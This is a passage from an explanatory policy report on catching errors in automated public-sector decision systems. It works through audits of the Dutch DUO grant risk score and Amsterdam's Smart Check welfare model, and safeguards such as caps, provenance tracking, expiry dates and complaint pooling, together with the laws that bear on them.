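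An audit of flagged cases alone shows how many flags are wrong, but not whom the system misses or whether it does better than chance. It can also make a group look guiltier than it is if that group is checked more often. Suppose groups A and B each have 10,000 students and a 4% rate of misuse. An agency that visits 2,000 students in A and 200 in B will find about 80 offenders in A and eight in B. Without accounting for the number of visits, misuse would appear ten times as common in A.

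From 2012 to 2023, DUO, the Dutch student finance agency, gave a risk score to students who received the higher grant for living away from their parents. It essentially multiplied points for the student's age and distance from the parents by a weight for the type of education, from 0.8 for university to 1.2 for the lowest vocational level. Staff then chose whom to visit at home. DUO recorded more misuse among students with a non-European background, and Algorithm Audit's *Bias analysis indirect discrimination in control process Dutch Executive Agency for Education* attributes this mainly to DUO inspecting them too often.

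DUO had also investigated random samples of 387 students in 2014 and 293 in 2017. According to Algorithm Audit's *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), the misuse rates in these samples were 3.6% and 3.8%, compared with 38.9% and 35.3% among the students DUO selected in 2014 and 2019. The selection process therefore found misuse about ten times as often as random selection, although most of the students it picked had done nothing wrong. The samples gave some support for using distance as a selection criterion, but not enough for using age or type of education. They contained only about 14 and 11 offenders, which in 2014 meant an average of roughly three for each of DUO's five age groups, and Algorithm Audit acknowledges that a larger sample might change the conclusion.

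Privacy law makes breakdowns by ethnicity harder. DUO did not record students' origins, so the auditors had to wait for grouped figures from the national statistics office. In *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) tried a method that does not need data on origin. The software starts with all the students in one cluster and repeatedly splits the cluster in which the outcome varies most. It then tests the differences on students it has set aside. For 2014 it found a cluster in which the profile rated 50% of students high-risk, against 3% and 19% in the other two. An estimated 41% of students in that cluster had a non-European background, against 10% and 17% in the others.

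The method compared how often students got a high score, not how often the score was wrong, because DUO had established whether the score was right for only 3,179 of nearly 300,000 students. It also ignored clusters of fewer than 5,000 students, so it would have missed a fault that affected a few hundred.

Random checks burden people who have given no cause for suspicion. DUO investigated about 373 honest students in 2014 to find 14 offenders. In *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering*, El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues still recommended mixing random samples with other ways of choosing welfare cases for review, to break feedback loops. An agency can reduce the burden by promising that an audit will have no consequences for the person, as Amsterdam did when it tested a new welfare algorithm.

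### Staged release and comparison groups: Amsterdam's Smart Check

In a staged release, an agency tries a system on a few people and expands it only after checking the results. Staff handle a comparison group's cases the old way over the same period, so the agency can see whether the new system is an improvement.

Amsterdam built Smart Check to choose which welfare applications its investigators should examine. The model learned from 3,400 past investigations and used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and the number of addresses on file, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). It did not use nationality, sex or age. The city required the model to be unbiased and to choose cases better than caseworkers did.

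Amsterdam staff ran the city's welfare fraud model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts then reinvestigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains that the model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The city also measured its caseworkers' errors, which agencies rarely do, and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. After the developers reweighted the training examples, the gap between nationalities almost disappeared in tests.

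In mid-2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the corrected model. It flagged more people than caseworkers had and was barely better at picking the right ones. The bias had also reversed, and Dutch nationals and women were now more likely to be wrongly flagged. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot. The project had cost an estimated €535,000, and the city had hoped it would save €2.4 million a year.

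The model flagged too many people, a shared error that only live use was likely to reveal. More than half of the training examples were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. Lighthouse Reports suggests that this made the score threshold too low, which would affect every applicant near it.

The evidence of reversed bias seems weaker. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. If the model wrongly flagged 160 people in a pool with equal numbers of men and women, about 88 would be women and 72 would be men, a gap that chance could easily produce. The project's manager wanted another 12 months of testing, which would have helped settle the question. But the model had also failed to outperform the caseworkers, so the city had a good reason to stop anyway.

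It is unclear whether the pilot had a proper comparison group. The Pulitzer Center reports that a person reviewed each application alongside the model, while Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening. The City of Amsterdam's entry in the public algorithm register mentions an enforcement employee who checked the model's result, which may explain why the two accounts differ. The city could have ensured a proper comparison group by sending a random half of the applications to caseworkers only.

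A pilot tests one version of a system under one set of conditions, so its results may not apply after the system changes. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC) piloted its child benefit checks, then moved the payroll check and lengthened the period it searched. Each stage of a rollout must also last long enough for people to report errors. If people need eight weeks to find their payslips and reply, an agency that sends 20,000 letters a week, as happened under Robodebt, will have sent 160,000 before it learns anything from the first batch.

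### Alarms and caps on volume

An agency can set an alarm for an unusual number of flags. If it flags an average of 100 people a week, and the flags are independent, the weekly total will nearly always stay between 70 and 130. A new formula that flags 1,000 people would immediately trigger an alarm set at 130.

As a register slowly goes out of date, the number of wrong flags might rise by only one each week. An alarm that compares each week with the previous month would never go off, though after a year the agency would be flagging about 152 people a week. An alarm that compares each week with a fixed baseline would go off within about seven months.

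Even a sudden change can leave the total unchanged, as happened when HMRC accidentally switched from a one-year to a five-year travel search. The surge in phone calls was a better signal, but HMRC had no rule requiring it to stop when calls rose, and it kept opening enquiries.

A cap works even if nobody has noticed a problem, because it limits how many decisions can take effect in a given period. A sensible basis for the cap is the number of appeals the agency can handle. However, a cap also delays correct decisions. HMRC restarted with 50 cases a week, and at that rate it would need about nine years to get through the 23,794 it had opened in a few months. Many parents who had really emigrated would be paid for longer.

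By one account, the Dutch childcare benefits model sent officials only 100 applications a month, which worked much like a cap. This limited how many families the model could harm, but it also meant that no month looked unusual, and the model counted foreign citizenship against applicants for years. A cap would not have helped in Minab, where a single wrong entry was enough to cause the harm.

### Tracing each entry to its origin

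Officials who find the same accusation in three databases may treat it as three pieces of evidence. Suppose the odds that a person is a real suspect are 1 to 1,000, and that an intelligence report is ten times as likely to name a real suspect as an innocent person. One report raises the odds to 1 to 100, and three independent reports would raise them to 1 to 1. If the three entries are copies of one report, an official who counts them separately will put the chance that the person is a real suspect at 50% when it is about 1%.

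Each entry needs a permanent identifier for the original report and a record of who copied it, so that software can count all copies of one report as a single source. When the original is corrected, its owner can then notify every recipient, and the system blocks any copy whose holder does not confirm the change within, say, a week. The judge in Ibrahim's case had to order a search of one list after another because removing her from the central database did not remove the copies.

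Some existing laws require those who correct a record to notify others who received it. The US Privacy Act requires agencies to record many disclosures and send corrections to the recipients, although agencies can exempt many law-enforcement and intelligence files from parts of the act. Article 19 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, requires whoever corrects personal data to tell each recipient, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort.

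One fact can also count twice within a single agency. DUO's risk score gave extra points to students who lived near their parents, and DUO then instructed staff to look for these students when choosing whom to visit. In 2014, students with the same postcode as their parents had an average score 3.7 times the general average, but were 8.3 times as likely to get a visit. Algorithm Audit recommended that DUO stop using the same criterion at several steps.

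A record of where each entry came from can show that three entries depend on one report, but not whether the report is true. It also doesn't show when analysts wrote separate reports after reading the same newspaper article. Adding these records to older databases is expensive because nobody recorded where many entries came from. It is safest to treat all entries of unknown origin about a person as one unverified source. Some evidence suggests that a working process for corrections helps. The Home Office removed thousands of wrong border records within about five months of opening one.

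### Expiry dates

An entry with an expiry date becomes unusable after that date until someone verifies it again. This catches entries that were once correct but have become outdated. If 2% of military sites change use each year, about 23% of entries left unchecked for 13 years will be wrong. Yearly checks would keep the share at around 2% or below.

The system has to block the use of entries past their expiry date, because officials can ignore a warning, as American commanders did before the Minab strike. A deadline alone is not enough either, because people can keep using overdue records, as they do with old US flood maps. Commanders would probably want to be able to override the block in an emergency. If so, a named officer should have to override each entry separately and give a reason, because a single order covering the whole list would make the block as easy to ignore as a warning.

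Verification must also involve new evidence. If an analyst only rereads the old file and enters today's date, the entry becomes more dangerous because it appears to have been checked recently. For a building, the software could require a recent image and a search of public maps before accepting the new date. Expiry does little to correct an entry that was wrong from the start unless the new evidence contradicts it.

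Checking 10,000 entries a year at an hour each would take about six full-time staff. Agencies can reduce the work by letting some kinds of entry last longer than others. For example, a record that someone is not a citizen can become outdated if that person naturalises, so it should expire much sooner than a record that someone is a citizen.

The effect of expiry depends on the purpose of the list. An expired target should become unavailable for attack, but a building on a no-strike list must stay protected after its entry expires. Removing expired entries from a watchlist risks dropping a dangerous person because an analyst missed a deadline. The agency could instead move the person to a less restrictive part of the list, with extra screening in place of a flight ban, while it looks for new evidence.

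### Pooling complaints

An appeal normally settles one case. Under a pooling rule, an agency that loses an appeal must record what caused the error, such as a particular formula or data feed, search for every other decision that relied on it, and suspend those decisions while it checks them. Had the Australian government done this after the first tribunal decision against income averaging, it could have stopped Robodebt years earlier.

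People outside the agency can also pool cases. In 2023 the Dutch broadcaster NOS and the news site Investico asked 32 lawyers about students whom DUO had accused of lying about where they lived. Of the lawyers' 376 cases, 97% involved students with ethnic minority roots, according to DutchNews.nl (2024). By comparison, estimates by Holstege and colleagues imply that about a fifth of the students the profile scored had a non-European background, although the two groups are defined differently.

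These were under 4% of the almost 10,000 students DUO had accused. DUO's selection criteria had been public since 2012, in letters to parliament and court rulings, but Algorithm Audit found no sign that lawyers, journalists or members of parliament had warned DUO that the criteria might be biased. People seem to have recognised the problem only when someone compared the outcomes.

The lawyers' cases were not a random sample, since some groups may be more likely to hire a lawyer, but they justified an investigation, which confirmed the bias. In October 2024 a Dutch court ruled that evidence from a discriminatory check was invalid. The government then announced €61 million in compensation for more than 10,000 students, according to Algorithm Audit.

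In a class action, one or a few people sue on behalf of everyone affected by the same rule, so even people who could never afford a lawyer may receive money. Class actions are slow, though. The last Robodebt payments should arrive almost nine years after the government stopped relying on averaging. A settlement can also leave the legal question undecided, and a court may exclude people who were subject to the same rule but did not suffer the same harm, as the US Supreme Court did with most of the consumers TransUnion had linked to a terrorist list.

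An ombudsman is cheaper than a court for the person complaining, and can usually investigate a pattern as well as a single case. But ombudsmen generally make recommendations instead of binding orders. Dutch officials assumed that the families their ombudsman had identified were an isolated group, and Australian officials misled their ombudsman. A legal duty to search for similar cases after an adverse report would have helped in the Netherlands, while the Australian Ombudsman also needed the power to get the original documents.

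Pooling complaints cannot reveal errors that nobody complains about. Most of Michigan's wrong fraud findings, for example, were found only when the state reviewed its own files. People on secret lists often cannot complain. A search for cases with the same cause will also return some people who did owe money, so the agency must still examine the cases before it decides what each person owes.

### Notice and a delay before harm

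Some errors are obvious to the person affected. A mother in Belfast who has been wrongly recorded as having emigrated knows that she came home through Dublin, and HMRC now gives parents at least a month to correct such mistakes before it suspends their payments. The government therefore pays an extra month's benefit to each person who really has emigrated, but people flagged by mistake can avoid going a month or more without payments.

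Notifying people works badly as a safeguard when an agency treats silence as agreement. In the Robodebt pilots, only about 40% of people made contact, so notice could at best have corrected about four in ten wrong debts. The Washington Times (2026) reports that some valid voters flagged by the SAVE citizenship check lost their registrations after they did not answer queries from election officials. In Travis County, Texas, a quarter of the people SAVE flagged had already proved their citizenship. Officials should search their own files before sending a letter, and look for other evidence if nobody replies.

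In targeting, notice to the suspect is generally impossible. A militant who learned he was on a list would hide, and an innocent man can't appeal after a strike has killed him. The law of war requires effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. That warning is meant to let people get away, so it doesn't let anyone correct the target's label. A warning might still have saved the children in Minab, but it would also have given the base next door time to prepare.

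Planners can sometimes delay a strike without giving notice. They could hold every newly listed or reactivated fixed site for a day while a separate team searches for evidence that it is civilian. They can't do this for a missile launcher that will move within the hour.

### What the law requires

Legislators have made some of these safeguards compulsory, mostly for welfare and other civilian decisions.

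| Law | Main duties | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| US Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act, 1988 | Verify a match, give notice and let the person contest it before cutting a benefit | Covers only federal benefits and federal staff records, with many exceptions |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Restricts decisions by automated means alone that have legal or similarly serious effects | A person's involvement can take a decision outside the rule |
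| EU AI Act | Suitable training data and human oversight for high-risk systems | Duties start in December 2027; military and national security systems are excluded |

The American computer matching law comes closest to addressing shared errors. Agencies need a written agreement for each matching programme, approval from an internal board and a cost-benefit analysis (Ortiz, 2022, *Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act*). If a match involves income, the statute requires the agency to confirm the amount, whether the person had use of it, and the period in which they had it. Robodebt's averaged income figures would have failed the last requirement.

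But the law protects only citizens and permanent residents, so it would not have helped most of the foreign students whose records the government ended in 2025. It also exempts some matching by law-enforcement, security, intelligence and tax agencies. Ortiz reports that agencies have disagreed about what counts as a matching programme, partly because of unclear guidance from the White House budget office.

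The wider Privacy Act applies to federal records used to check voters, even though these checks are not a benefit programme. In *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled that the expanded SAVE system broke that act's rules on disclosure and public consultation, as well as other laws. The judge also wrote that agencies had used citizenship data they knew to be unreliable. The Supreme Court has put the ruling on hold.

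Article 22 of the GDPR allows fully automated decisions in a few situations, such as when a law authorises them and provides safeguards. It is less clear when a risk score counts as an automated decision if an official acts on it. In 2023 the EU's highest court held that a credit score counts if a lender relies on it heavily, and the Dutch government's lawyers later thought that automated risk selection probably could too. Even a broad reading of the article would do little about shared errors, because an official who reads the same wrong record as the software satisfies the requirement for human involvement but is no more likely to notice the mistake.

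The EU AI Act's high-risk category includes many systems used in public benefits decisions, policing and border control. Providers must use training and test data that are relevant, representative and as free of errors as possible. This requirement could catch a model that learned to identify fraud from biased investigations, but not a population register that goes out of date after the model is in use. People who oversee a system must be able to understand its limits and override it, and must know about the tendency to defer to machines. For some biometric identification, two people must confirm a match, but the same poor photograph could mislead both.

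These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those for law enforcement. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the amendment also widened the legal basis for using personal data to detect bias. This should make audits by ethnic group easier.

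The EU's AI Act does not cover systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not apply to a European equivalent of Lavender or SKYNET. It may not cover simple formulas either, because its definition of AI is not meant to include systems that only carry out rules written by people. A formula like Robodebt's could therefore misclassify hundreds of thousands of people without being subject to any of the act's duties.

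### Cost, secrecy and speed

Agencies object that checking takes money from the services they provide. If auditors need four hours to establish the truth in each case, a sample of 300 takes 1,200 hours, or about eight months of one person's work. That is a serious expense for a small town with a few hundred claimants, but not for a government that plans hundreds of thousands of reviews. The second Robodebt settlement alone could cost A$548.5 million. Caps and delays are harder to justify on cost because they also postpone correct decisions. Agencies can reasonably relax them once random audits have found few errors in each part of the system.

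Secrecy is a strong reason not to warn a suspect, but a much weaker reason to avoid internal checks. Auditors with security clearance can test a random sample of a watchlist and publish the error rate without naming anyone. A coded identifier can show that two entries come from the same informant without revealing who it is. The main danger is that the auditors use the same loose definitions as the people they are checking. An agency could reduce this risk by having a court or an independent inspector choose the sample and decide in advance what counts as an error.

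The time available for checking varies. A benefits office can usually wait a month. A border officer has only minutes, but the agency that listed the traveller had much longer. Most fixed military targets have been on file for years, so staff can check them before a war begins. A crew that finds a moving missile launcher may have almost no time. Even then, analysts can take a random sample of the previous week's strikes and look for evidence that was not in the target files, early enough for commanders to change the rules for later strikes.
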